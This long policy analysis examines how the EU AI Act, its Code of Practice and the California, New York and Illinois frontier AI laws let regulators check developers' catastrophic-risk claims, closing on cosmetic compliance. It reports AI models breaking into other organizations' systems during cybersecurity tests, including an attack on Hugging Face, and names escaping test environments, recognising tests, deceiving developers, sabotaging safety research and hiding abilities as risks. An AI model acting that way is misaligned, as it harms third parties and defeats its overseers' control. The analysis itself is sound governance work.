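Suppose a regulator decides that AI may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic. It estimates that 100 people a year would try to cause one with a model's help, so that help may raise each person's chance of success by at most 1 in a million. It then asks experts what score on a laboratory troubleshooting test would indicate that a model gives that much help. If they say 60%, the rule requires specified safeguards on every model that scores 60% or more. Both the developer and outsiders can run the test.

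If 1,000 people try instead of 100, the threshold is ten times too lax, but a developer that followed the rule has still complied. The regulator is responsible for the error and can correct it, just as the Dutch state is responsible for its flood formulas. This method also avoids the addition problem for misuse, because the calculation starts from all the attackers, whichever company's model they use. It would not avoid the problem for loss of control, where each new model could be a separate source of danger.

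Koessler and colleagues would let regulators allow companies to set their own capability thresholds, but those companies would still have an incentive to estimate the risk as low. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates show to be too lax, if the model's abilities bring substantial benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. That is sensible for a company trying out a new method, but in a legal duty it would give the developer back the decision that the cap was supposed to take away.

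Koessler and colleagues also see a limited direct use for risk thresholds. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company would have to notify its board or the regulator, or run further tests with outside evaluators. A false alarm would then lead to some extra testing instead of a canceled release, so a rough estimate would be good enough.

The arrangement still depends on the test score being a reasonable guide to the danger. But risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm and how well society can defend itself, and both can change while a model's score stays the same. The regulator would therefore have to repeat its calculation regularly, with similarly uncertain estimates each time.

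## What can the EU check under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the models' risks. It doesn't cap the probability of a catastrophe, which avoids the problems of proving compliance with a cap. A voluntary code lets each developer define acceptable risk for itself. The European Commission enforces the Act's rules for these models through its AI Office, and since August 2, 2026, it has been able to test models itself and fine developers. It can check much of the process a developer used to judge a model's risk, but it has much less to check the judgment itself against.

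### What Article 55 requires

The Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This threshold covered every frontier model in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely, with serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is broader than catastrophic risk and contains no probability or number of deaths.

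Article 55 of the Act gives four duties to the provider of such a model, meaning the company that puts it on the EU market:

- evaluate the model with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on

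The duty to evaluate concerns process, and the duty to report concerns disclosure. The other two require results, but neither sets a numerical threshold. Article 55 does not specify how far a provider must mitigate a risk, so a provider that cut a very large risk by a tenth could claim to have mitigated it. The standard of "acceptable" risk comes from the code, not from Article 55.

A provider can rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. Following the code gives less protection than following a standard would, because the Act grants a "presumption of conformity" only for standards. A provider that follows neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

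### How the Code of Practice turns the duties into steps

Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined. The code's Safety and Security chapter (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025) covers models with systemic risk.

A provider first writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office. For each model, it then identifies the systemic risks, which must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of each harm, but may express the estimate in words instead of numbers.

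Next, the provider decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four risks, it must define measurable capability thresholds, called "risk tiers", at least one of which the model has not yet reached. The provider chooses the tiers and explains in its framework why using them keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case tests understate the model's capabilities, the model is later improved or safeguards fail. It may continue developing or selling the model only if it finds the risks acceptable by these criteria.

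Suppose a provider decides that a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards once it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 42%. With a safety margin of five percentage points, the cutoff is 45% and the provider can release the model without them, but with a margin of ten points, the cutoff is 40% and it can't. The code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure, so the provider could choose either, and it will usually know the score before anyone outside the company does. A provider that committed to a margin in its framework before testing would be easier to trust.

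The provider reports all this to the AI Office in a model report, normally by the time it releases the model. In the report, the provider must justify its finding that the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margin and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These conditions are useful to a regulator because they commit the provider in advance to what would prove it wrong. The provider must also include sample inputs and outputs from its tests, so that the AI Office can look at what the model did instead of relying on a score.

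Outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The provider can skip them if it judges for itself that the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. In that case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

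The deadlines for a first report on a serious incident are much more exact. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved.

### What the AI Office would compare

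| Duty | Type | What the AI Office would compare |
|---|---|---|
| Keep systemic risks acceptable | Result | Evidence about the model with the provider's own criteria |
| Protect the model from theft | Result | The provider's defenses with the attackers it planned for |
| Define risk tiers and a safety margin | Process | The framework with the code's conditions for criteria |
| Evaluate the model | Process | The provider's tests with the best methods available |
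| Use outside evaluators | Process | The evaluators' work, or the reason for having none, with the code's conditions |
| Assign responsibility for risk | Process | Job descriptions and budgets with the roles listed in the code |
| Submit a model report | Disclosure | The report with the required contents and with the provider's internal records |
| Report serious incidents | Disclosure | The date of the report with the date the provider learned of the incident |

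The process duties are the easiest to check, and officials can spell them out in great detail. For example, the code requires a provider to assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses ordinary methods of legal interpretation to turn this one commitment into a detailed checklist. An official could go through the list at a company in a few days, but the company could pass every item and still release a dangerous model.

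Process duties can also be demanding when companies are held to an outside standard. According to the code's introduction, signatories will often have to use at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. If independent researchers can get a model to complete 65% of the hacking tasks and the provider's own tests reached only 42%, the AI Office can object to the provider's methods without estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

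The AI Office can check disclosure duties when it has another source of information. It can compare the date on a report with internal messages, but it may never learn of an incident that the provider kept to itself. This is one reason to have channels for tips. On July 31, 2026, the Commission opened a channel for companies that build products on a model to complain about the model's provider, according to *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission also has a whistleblower tool.

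The duty to keep risks acceptable comes closest to an outcome-based duty for catastrophic risk. As with protection against theft, the provider supplies both the evidence and the standard. The AI Office can replace the provider's evidence with its own, but the code does not give it a standard to replace the provider's. The code requires only that the provider's standard be "appropriate".

### The Commission's powers

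The Commission prefers to talk first. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers when these are not sufficient. There are four main ones:

- **Requests for information.** Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance.
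- **Evaluations.** Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The AI Office can do this to check compliance when the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, beforehand.
- **Measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider mitigate a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.
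- **Fines.** Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. One with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The fine can be for breaking the Act's rules, refusing information or access, giving misleading answers, or ignoring a requested measure. The Commission can therefore punish a provider for obstructing an investigation without first proving anything about the model's risk.

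Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted on July 20, 2026, gives evaluators strong access rights. The Commission can demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behavior) and any level of access the provider's own employees have. It can make the provider switch off logging so the provider can't see what the evaluators are testing. When choosing experts, it must consider whether they had contracts with the provider, or with any other provider, in the previous 12 months.

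These rights largely address the complaint that the only evidence comes from the developer. However, they do not provide the staff or methods the AI Office needs to use them, and its evaluators will face the same testing problems as developers, including models that recognize when they are being tested.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, dates the first requests to August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but that can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on the requests on August 26.

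Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had sent questions about safety and security to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not name the companies. Separate requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies.

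It isn't entirely clear how binding the requests were. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", and the Commission distinguishes simple requests from those it makes by formal decision. According to Euractiv, companies are legally required to answer, but a company that ignores a request risks a fine only after the Commission sends a second request.

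The safety questions that Virkkunen described were all about process, not whether a company's criteria for acceptable risk were sound. Process is a sensible place for a new enforcement office to start, and the answers could support later evaluations, but they will not show how the AI Office judges a risk.

The Commission has also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, including the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission found the companies' voluntary accounts inadequate. Some experts doubt that the Act applies, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official replied that the Act can apply if a model escapes from its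 test environment and affects the EU market.

This dispute matters for catastrophic risk because a model might escape its developer's control during testing, before release. The Commission can point out that Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's "development", but this doesn't settle whether a model has to be on the market before the duty begins.

By mid-September the Commission was building secure test environments where it could examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. As far as was publicly known in early December 2026, the Commission had not completed an evaluation under Article 92, requested a measure under Article 93 or fined any provider of a general-purpose model.

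### When the AI Office disagrees with the provider

Suppose the provider in the earlier example, with a tier at 50% and a margin of five points, releases its model after it scores 42%. In its model report, the provider declares the risk of cyberattacks acceptable. If the AI Office disagrees, its options depend on its reason.

The AI Office can most easily check whether a provider followed its own criteria. If the provider promised a ten-point margin in its framework and used five in its report, the AI Office only has to compare the two documents. It can check a disputed score nearly as easily, because it can demand the test records under Article 91 and then run its own tests under Article 92. If its experts get a score of 65% because they gave the model better tools and more time, the model is over the provider's own limit, and the provider has to explain why its tests produced a much lower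 score.

The case is much harder if everyone accepts the score of 42% but the AI Office thinks the tier should have been 30%. The provider has followed its criteria exactly, and the AI Office objects that the criteria themselves are unsound. Unsound criteria breach the code, which requires appropriate tiers and a justification of how they keep the risk acceptable. But the code is voluntary, so breaching it does not automatically breach the Act. The provider can no longer use the code to demonstrate compliance and has to show that it met Article 55 by other adequate means.

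The Commission would then have to argue that a provider using an unsound standard has not properly assessed or mitigated the risk, as Article 55 requires. This argument seems right when the standard is plainly unreasonable, such as a tier that no foreseeable model could reach. If the choice is between 30% and 50%, the provider could answer that the Act sets no level and that it gave its reasons. If it had sent its framework to the AI Office a year earlier and heard no objection, it could also deny negligence, and the Commission can fine a provider only for intent or negligence. Unsound criteria are therefore better understood as evidence of a breach than as a breach in themselves.

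The first paragraph of Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mostly with documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but not with Article 55. To request mitigation of a systemic risk, the Commission must use a different clause, which applies only where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk.

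Because this clause refers to the risk and not to a breach, the AI Office doesn't have to prove that the provider's criteria were unsound. But it does need evidence about the risk, and getting 42% again on the same test would add nothing. The Office might recruit people with modest hacking skills to attack a replica of a company's network, half of them with the model's help. If those with help succeeded five times as often, that would be some evidence for the concern, although officials would still have to judge how much damage real attackers would do. How closely the EU's courts would examine that judgment is a separate question.

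The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model does not mention an evaluation. Read literally, it would let the Commission remove a model from the market without evaluating it, as long as removal was "necessary and appropriate", even though the Commission would need an evaluation before requesting an extra safeguard. In practice, a recall without an evaluation would be hard to defend, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. Under the 2026 implementing regulation, the Commission can also order urgent interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage. These measures require a prima facie finding of an infringement, so it again matters whether unsound criteria breach Article 55.

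Most disagreements would probably end in a settlement. The AI Office can open a structured dialogue, and if the provider offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. To impose a fine instead, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. Settling appeals to both sides because neither has to prove where the tier should be, but it leaves the next provider with no ruling on what counts as an acceptable risk.

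### Should providers write their own criteria?

Defenders of the code compare it with Article 55 alone. According to a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, the code turns high-level requirements into concrete standards that will probably make companies' practices safer. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, called the Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and described it as a minimum standard of practice. On this view, provider-written criteria are an improvement because a company has to commit to something measurable and explain it to a regulator.

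No regulator yet knows the right cutoff score for a hacking test, so letting several companies propose criteria may also be the fastest way to find out which ones work.

Critics mainly complain that the code requires a justification without defining what makes one adequate. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that providers present value judgments as technical method. For example, when OpenAI tested the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which had learned to refuse dangerous requests, it counted refusals as successes, which guards against underestimating the model. She considers this defensible but points out that it is a choice about which error to prefer, and that nothing obliges a provider to present it as a choice. Another provider could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for the same behavior.

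Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the discretion the Act leaves to providers, together with industry's role in writing standards, could weaken the constraints on AI systems that act on their own. They also doubt that governments currently have the technical expertise to compensate.

The critics can also use a distinction in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* between general risk management standards, which concern risks to an organization's own objectives, and safety standards, which concern harm to people. Companies routinely decide how much risk to accept, and general standards such as ISO 31000 expect them to. But when a company accepts a chance of an epidemic, rather than a high chance of losing its own money, the people who would bear most of the harm have no say in its criteria.

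Martino Lena does not want regulators to set the criteria, because she thinks that is overly optimistic given the pace of the technology. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which a provider has to make a value judgment, and that each provider state its choice at each point. The AI Office could then compare providers. If four of them set their hacking tier near 30% on the same test and a fifth set its tier at 50%, the fifth would have to explain the difference. These comparisons would give the AI Office a standard that no single provider controls, which the code now lacks. They would not help if all five providers were too lenient, and competition gives them a reason to be lenient.

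The AI Office has begun to limit what the criteria may contain. Some providers' frameworks include a marginal-risk clause, which lets them release a riskier model if competitors have released comparable ones. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, and that pointing to a competitor was not enough. The office had not yet settled how a provider should prove that a competitor's model is as risky as its own.

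## What can California, New York and Illinois check?

California, New York and Illinois all have laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and report certain incidents. Unlike the EU's code, these laws don't require developers to keep risk acceptable. A state official can compare what a developer does with what it promised, but has no legal basis for objecting that it promised too little. The California and New York legislatures both passed stricter bills that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

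### The bans that did not become law

California's SB 1047, which passed in 2024, would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties. The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which passed in 2025, had a similar ban. Both were outcome-based duties for catastrophic risk.

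Applying the word "unreasonable" still raises the measurement problem, even though the word sets no numerical limit. In American negligence cases, judges often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented on average. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would halve the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster. If that chance is 1 in 100, the safeguard saves an average of $5 million a year, and leaving it out is unreasonable. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it saves $50,000, and leaving it out is reasonable. A court could also have compared the developer with its competitors, so the ban would probably have worked against a company that skipped precautions everyone else took, but it would have done less about a risk that the whole industry underestimated.

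The bill was stricter when Senator Scott Wiener introduced it. *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objected that developers would have to predict a model's abilities before training it and certify the prediction under penalty of perjury. Wiener later dropped the perjury penalty and settled on a duty of reasonable care.

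Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 anyway in September 2024. In *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), the industry association CCIA attributes the veto to the bill's breadth and its failure to focus on risk. He complained in particular that it singled out models by their size and cost. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, also selects models by the computing power used to train them, so his stated reasons explain only part of the change. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, several states' frontier AI bills had shifted from liability toward transparency.

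After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts. According to the newsletter *AISN #63*, the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities, and SB 53 was an attempt to write these into law. In the bill's findings, the legislature said it intended to create more transparency but that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care", which SB 1047 would have made a legal duty.

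New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. IAPP's *The New Frontier* reports that she signed the amendment in March 2026, which brought the law into line with California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* reports that the earlier differences had raised concerns about a patchwork of rules for companies that operate nationwide. The difficulty of measuring catastrophic risk does not seem to have been the main official reason for dropping either ban, although ITIF had raised a version of that objection.

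### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

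- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

The definition sets no probability and lets the developer decide first what "material" means. It also omits some harms that the EU's code covers. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step in an attack on a power grid, the cyberattack clause would probably not apply, because people would be overseeing the attack.

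A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten topics, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, and its use of outside assessors. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

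In the earlier example of a 50% threshold for hacking tasks, a developer that releases a model scoring 55% without extra safeguards has broken its framework and therefore the law. If the attorney general thinks the threshold should have been 30%, they can't challenge it under SB 53. The developer can also raise the threshold to 60%. It must publish a material change and its justification within 30 days, but the law doesn't require a good justification.

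A large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. These summaries could be valuable, since outsiders cannot test a model that a company has not released. But the law requires the office only to set up a confidential channel for the summaries and limit who can read them, not to check them.

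The ban on materially false or misleading statements is the state's best chance to challenge a developer's claims about risk. Suppose a developer announces that the risk from a new model is "very low" while its own analysts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100. The attorney general could argue that the announcement was misleading without knowing the true probability, because the internal estimate contradicts it. If the analysts had never made an estimate, the attorney general would have much less evidence. The ban also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Developers therefore have an unfortunate incentive to keep staff from writing down alarming numbers, since doing so reduces their legal risk.

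Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law counts four kinds of incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
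- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

Most near misses are not on this list. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that Wiener calls this a mistake. An attack on another company's computers that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion could only be an incident of the fourth kind, and the developer is the first to judge whether the model deceived it and what any deception implies. The EU's code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches that injure nobody.

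### Who enforces it, and with what

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion a year, whereas the EU could fine the same company up to 3%. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the earlier bill had penalties of up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $500 million to train, those maximums would have been $50 million and $150 million. The penalty clause in SB 53 applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and avoid misleading statements about risk, but the clause sets no penalty if they don't.

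Unlike the EU's AI Office, state officials have no power under the law to test a model. The attorney general can use general investigative powers to demand documents, but needs a reason to investigate. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. If an employee shows that reporting a danger or a violation contributed to their dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. But this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices that a promised test never took place may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created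 Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of eligible employees.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the act's remaining differences from SB 53 as minor but meaningful. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. The act also creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. A permanent office could matter more than the higher penalty, because its staff would have time to read the frameworks closely and notice when one company's differs from the rest.

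Illinois went further on checking with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first American law to do so. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and the duties about frameworks begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay gives auditors time to build expertise. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

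Latham & Watkins describes the Illinois audits as compliance audits. An auditor can find that a developer skipped a test its framework required, without waiting for a whistleblower. But a developer that stays within a lax threshold still complies, even if the auditor thinks the threshold should be stricter. In California, hiring an auditor remains voluntary.

The table lists the main duties, with California's penalties except for the Illinois audit. Nowhere does anyone compare a model's risk with a limit.

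| Duty | What is compared with what | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The document with the law's list of topics | Attorney general; any reader can complain | Up to $1 million |
| Follow the framework | The developer's conduct with its own document | Attorney general; in Illinois also an auditor, from 2028 | Up to $1 million |
| Publish a report on each new model | The report with the required contents | Attorney general; any reader can complain | Up to $1 million |
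| Send summaries of the risk from internal use | The summaries with the developer's schedule | Office of Emergency Services receives them; attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million |
| Make no false or misleading statements | The statement with what the developer knew | Attorney general | Up to $1 million |
| Report critical safety incidents | The date of the report with the date of discovery | Office of Emergency Services reviews reports; attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million |
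| Do not retaliate against whistleblowers | The developer's reason for its action with the evidence of retaliation | A court, if the employee sues | Court orders and the employee's legal fees |
| Undergo a yearly audit (Illinois, from 2028) | The developer's records with the law and its framework | Independent auditor | Action by the Illinois attorney general |

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

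The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" capability threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was treating a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

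The rating required extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that, to prevent people from misusing the model, the company trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework also required safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. It alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both the allegation and OpenAI's response.

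OpenAI answered that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the second set of safeguards was necessary only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the report it published with the model. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that ability, citing proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts. It has also said that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

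The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. California's attorney general would not say whether an investigation was under way.

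A court would first have to decide what the framework meant. If it accepted the Midas Project's reading, it would only need to check OpenAI's records to see whether the safeguards were in place. If it accepted OpenAI's reading, it would have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI had no settled test. Outsiders could run their own tests, but they would then have to argue about how much autonomy counts as "long-range".

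It's also unclear how a court should read an ambiguous framework. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favor the Midas Project. But they are also reluctant to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule, which would favor OpenAI. The good-faith exemption would not settle this, because it applies to false statements, not failures to follow the framework.

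The dispute was about a framework that OpenAI wrote itself. Even if the Midas Project read it correctly, OpenAI could apparently have avoided a breach by amending it before the release and publishing its reasons. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said the law requires companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice, communicate honestly about it and change it as needed. Neither side had to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. OpenAI was also exposed to the accusation because it had rated the model High as a precaution. If it had waited for definitive evidence, that rating and its duties might not have applied.

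### Does the approach produce evidence?

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a source of evidence for later laws. They argue that regulating early may entrench bad policies, while regulating late may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence. Some of the report's writers have close ties to the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead Newsom's expert group and has since joined Anthropic, and another writer now works for the Office of Emergency Services.

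John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, takes a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws. He calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

Singer and colleagues also say the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. The text of SB 53 gives this claim little support, since the state can receive reports and sue but has no special power to test anything. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that Newsom's own expert group had warned that transparency alone was not enough and that independent verification was necessary. Singer and colleagues accept that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

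It is too early to judge how much evidence the law will produce. The state's first annual reports on incidents and on whistleblowers' complaints are due from January 2027, and both will contain only anonymized and aggregated information. The state does not have to release the summaries on internal use under its public records law. Outside researchers will therefore rely mainly on the published frameworks and model reports, which the major developers had often produced voluntarily. The law has made these documents harder to abandon and riskier to falsify, but it has added less new public information than one might expect from a transparency law.

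Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step but an inadequate model for a federal law. The group says a company could publish a framework admitting that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk. This is somewhat overstated. SB 53 defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so an empty one might not qualify, though a very weak one would. The group also says a company that discovers a substantial risk in a model already in use has no duty to reduce it. This is true of the statute, but a company that promises in its framework to reduce such a risk must keep that promise until it changes the framework.

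A Stanford Law School review, *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". That is a little harsh, because a developer can be sued for not carrying out its intentions. But the critics are right that nobody in California can reject the intentions themselves. Newsom has said the law "does a little, not enough", and in November 2026 the state proposed going further by setting safety and security standards for developers.

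Whether states can keep building on these laws depends partly on Congress. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On November 19, Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed letting states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. Under the original wording, a state could not require stricter audits even if it learned from its incident reports that developers needed them.

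## When does compliance become paperwork?

Under the EU code and the three state laws, officials mostly read documents that the developer wrote, so a developer could produce excellent documents without becoming any safer. Meeting a rule's formal requirements without reducing risk as the rule was meant to do is called cosmetic compliance.

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec reviewed research on corporate compliance programs, such as codes of conduct, training and hotlines, and found little evidence that they deterred misconduct. American law often treats companies more leniently for having them. Under federal sentencing guidelines from 1991, for example, a convicted company with an ordinary record faced a fine of one to two times a base amount, and an effective compliance program cut this to between 0.4 and 0.8 times.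 Krawiec concluded that the programs may largely be for show, earning companies legitimacy and lower penalties while society pays for measures that don't work.

She partly blamed vague laws. When a statute doesn't define an effective program, lawyers, consultants and the companies themselves define it, and they have reasons to prefer a definition that is easy to document. Terms such as an "appropriate" safety margin give AI developers the same opportunity.

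The sociologist Lauren Edelman found a similar pattern in employment law. American civil rights laws banned discrimination but gave employers little guidance on how to show compliance, so employers created anti-discrimination offices and complaint procedures. Edelman called these symbolic structures because they displayed a commitment to the law whether or not they changed how managers treated people. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and her colleagues examined about a thousand federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly took the existence of these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. This matters for AI because courts are supposed to check what developers claim about their own conduct.

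Auditors don't necessarily solve the problem. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) that when an activity is too complex to inspect directly, auditors check the organization's system for checking itself. For example, they might confirm that a hospital has a procedure for reviewing surgical errors without finding out whether surgeons make fewer errors.

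### Why a firm spends money on the document

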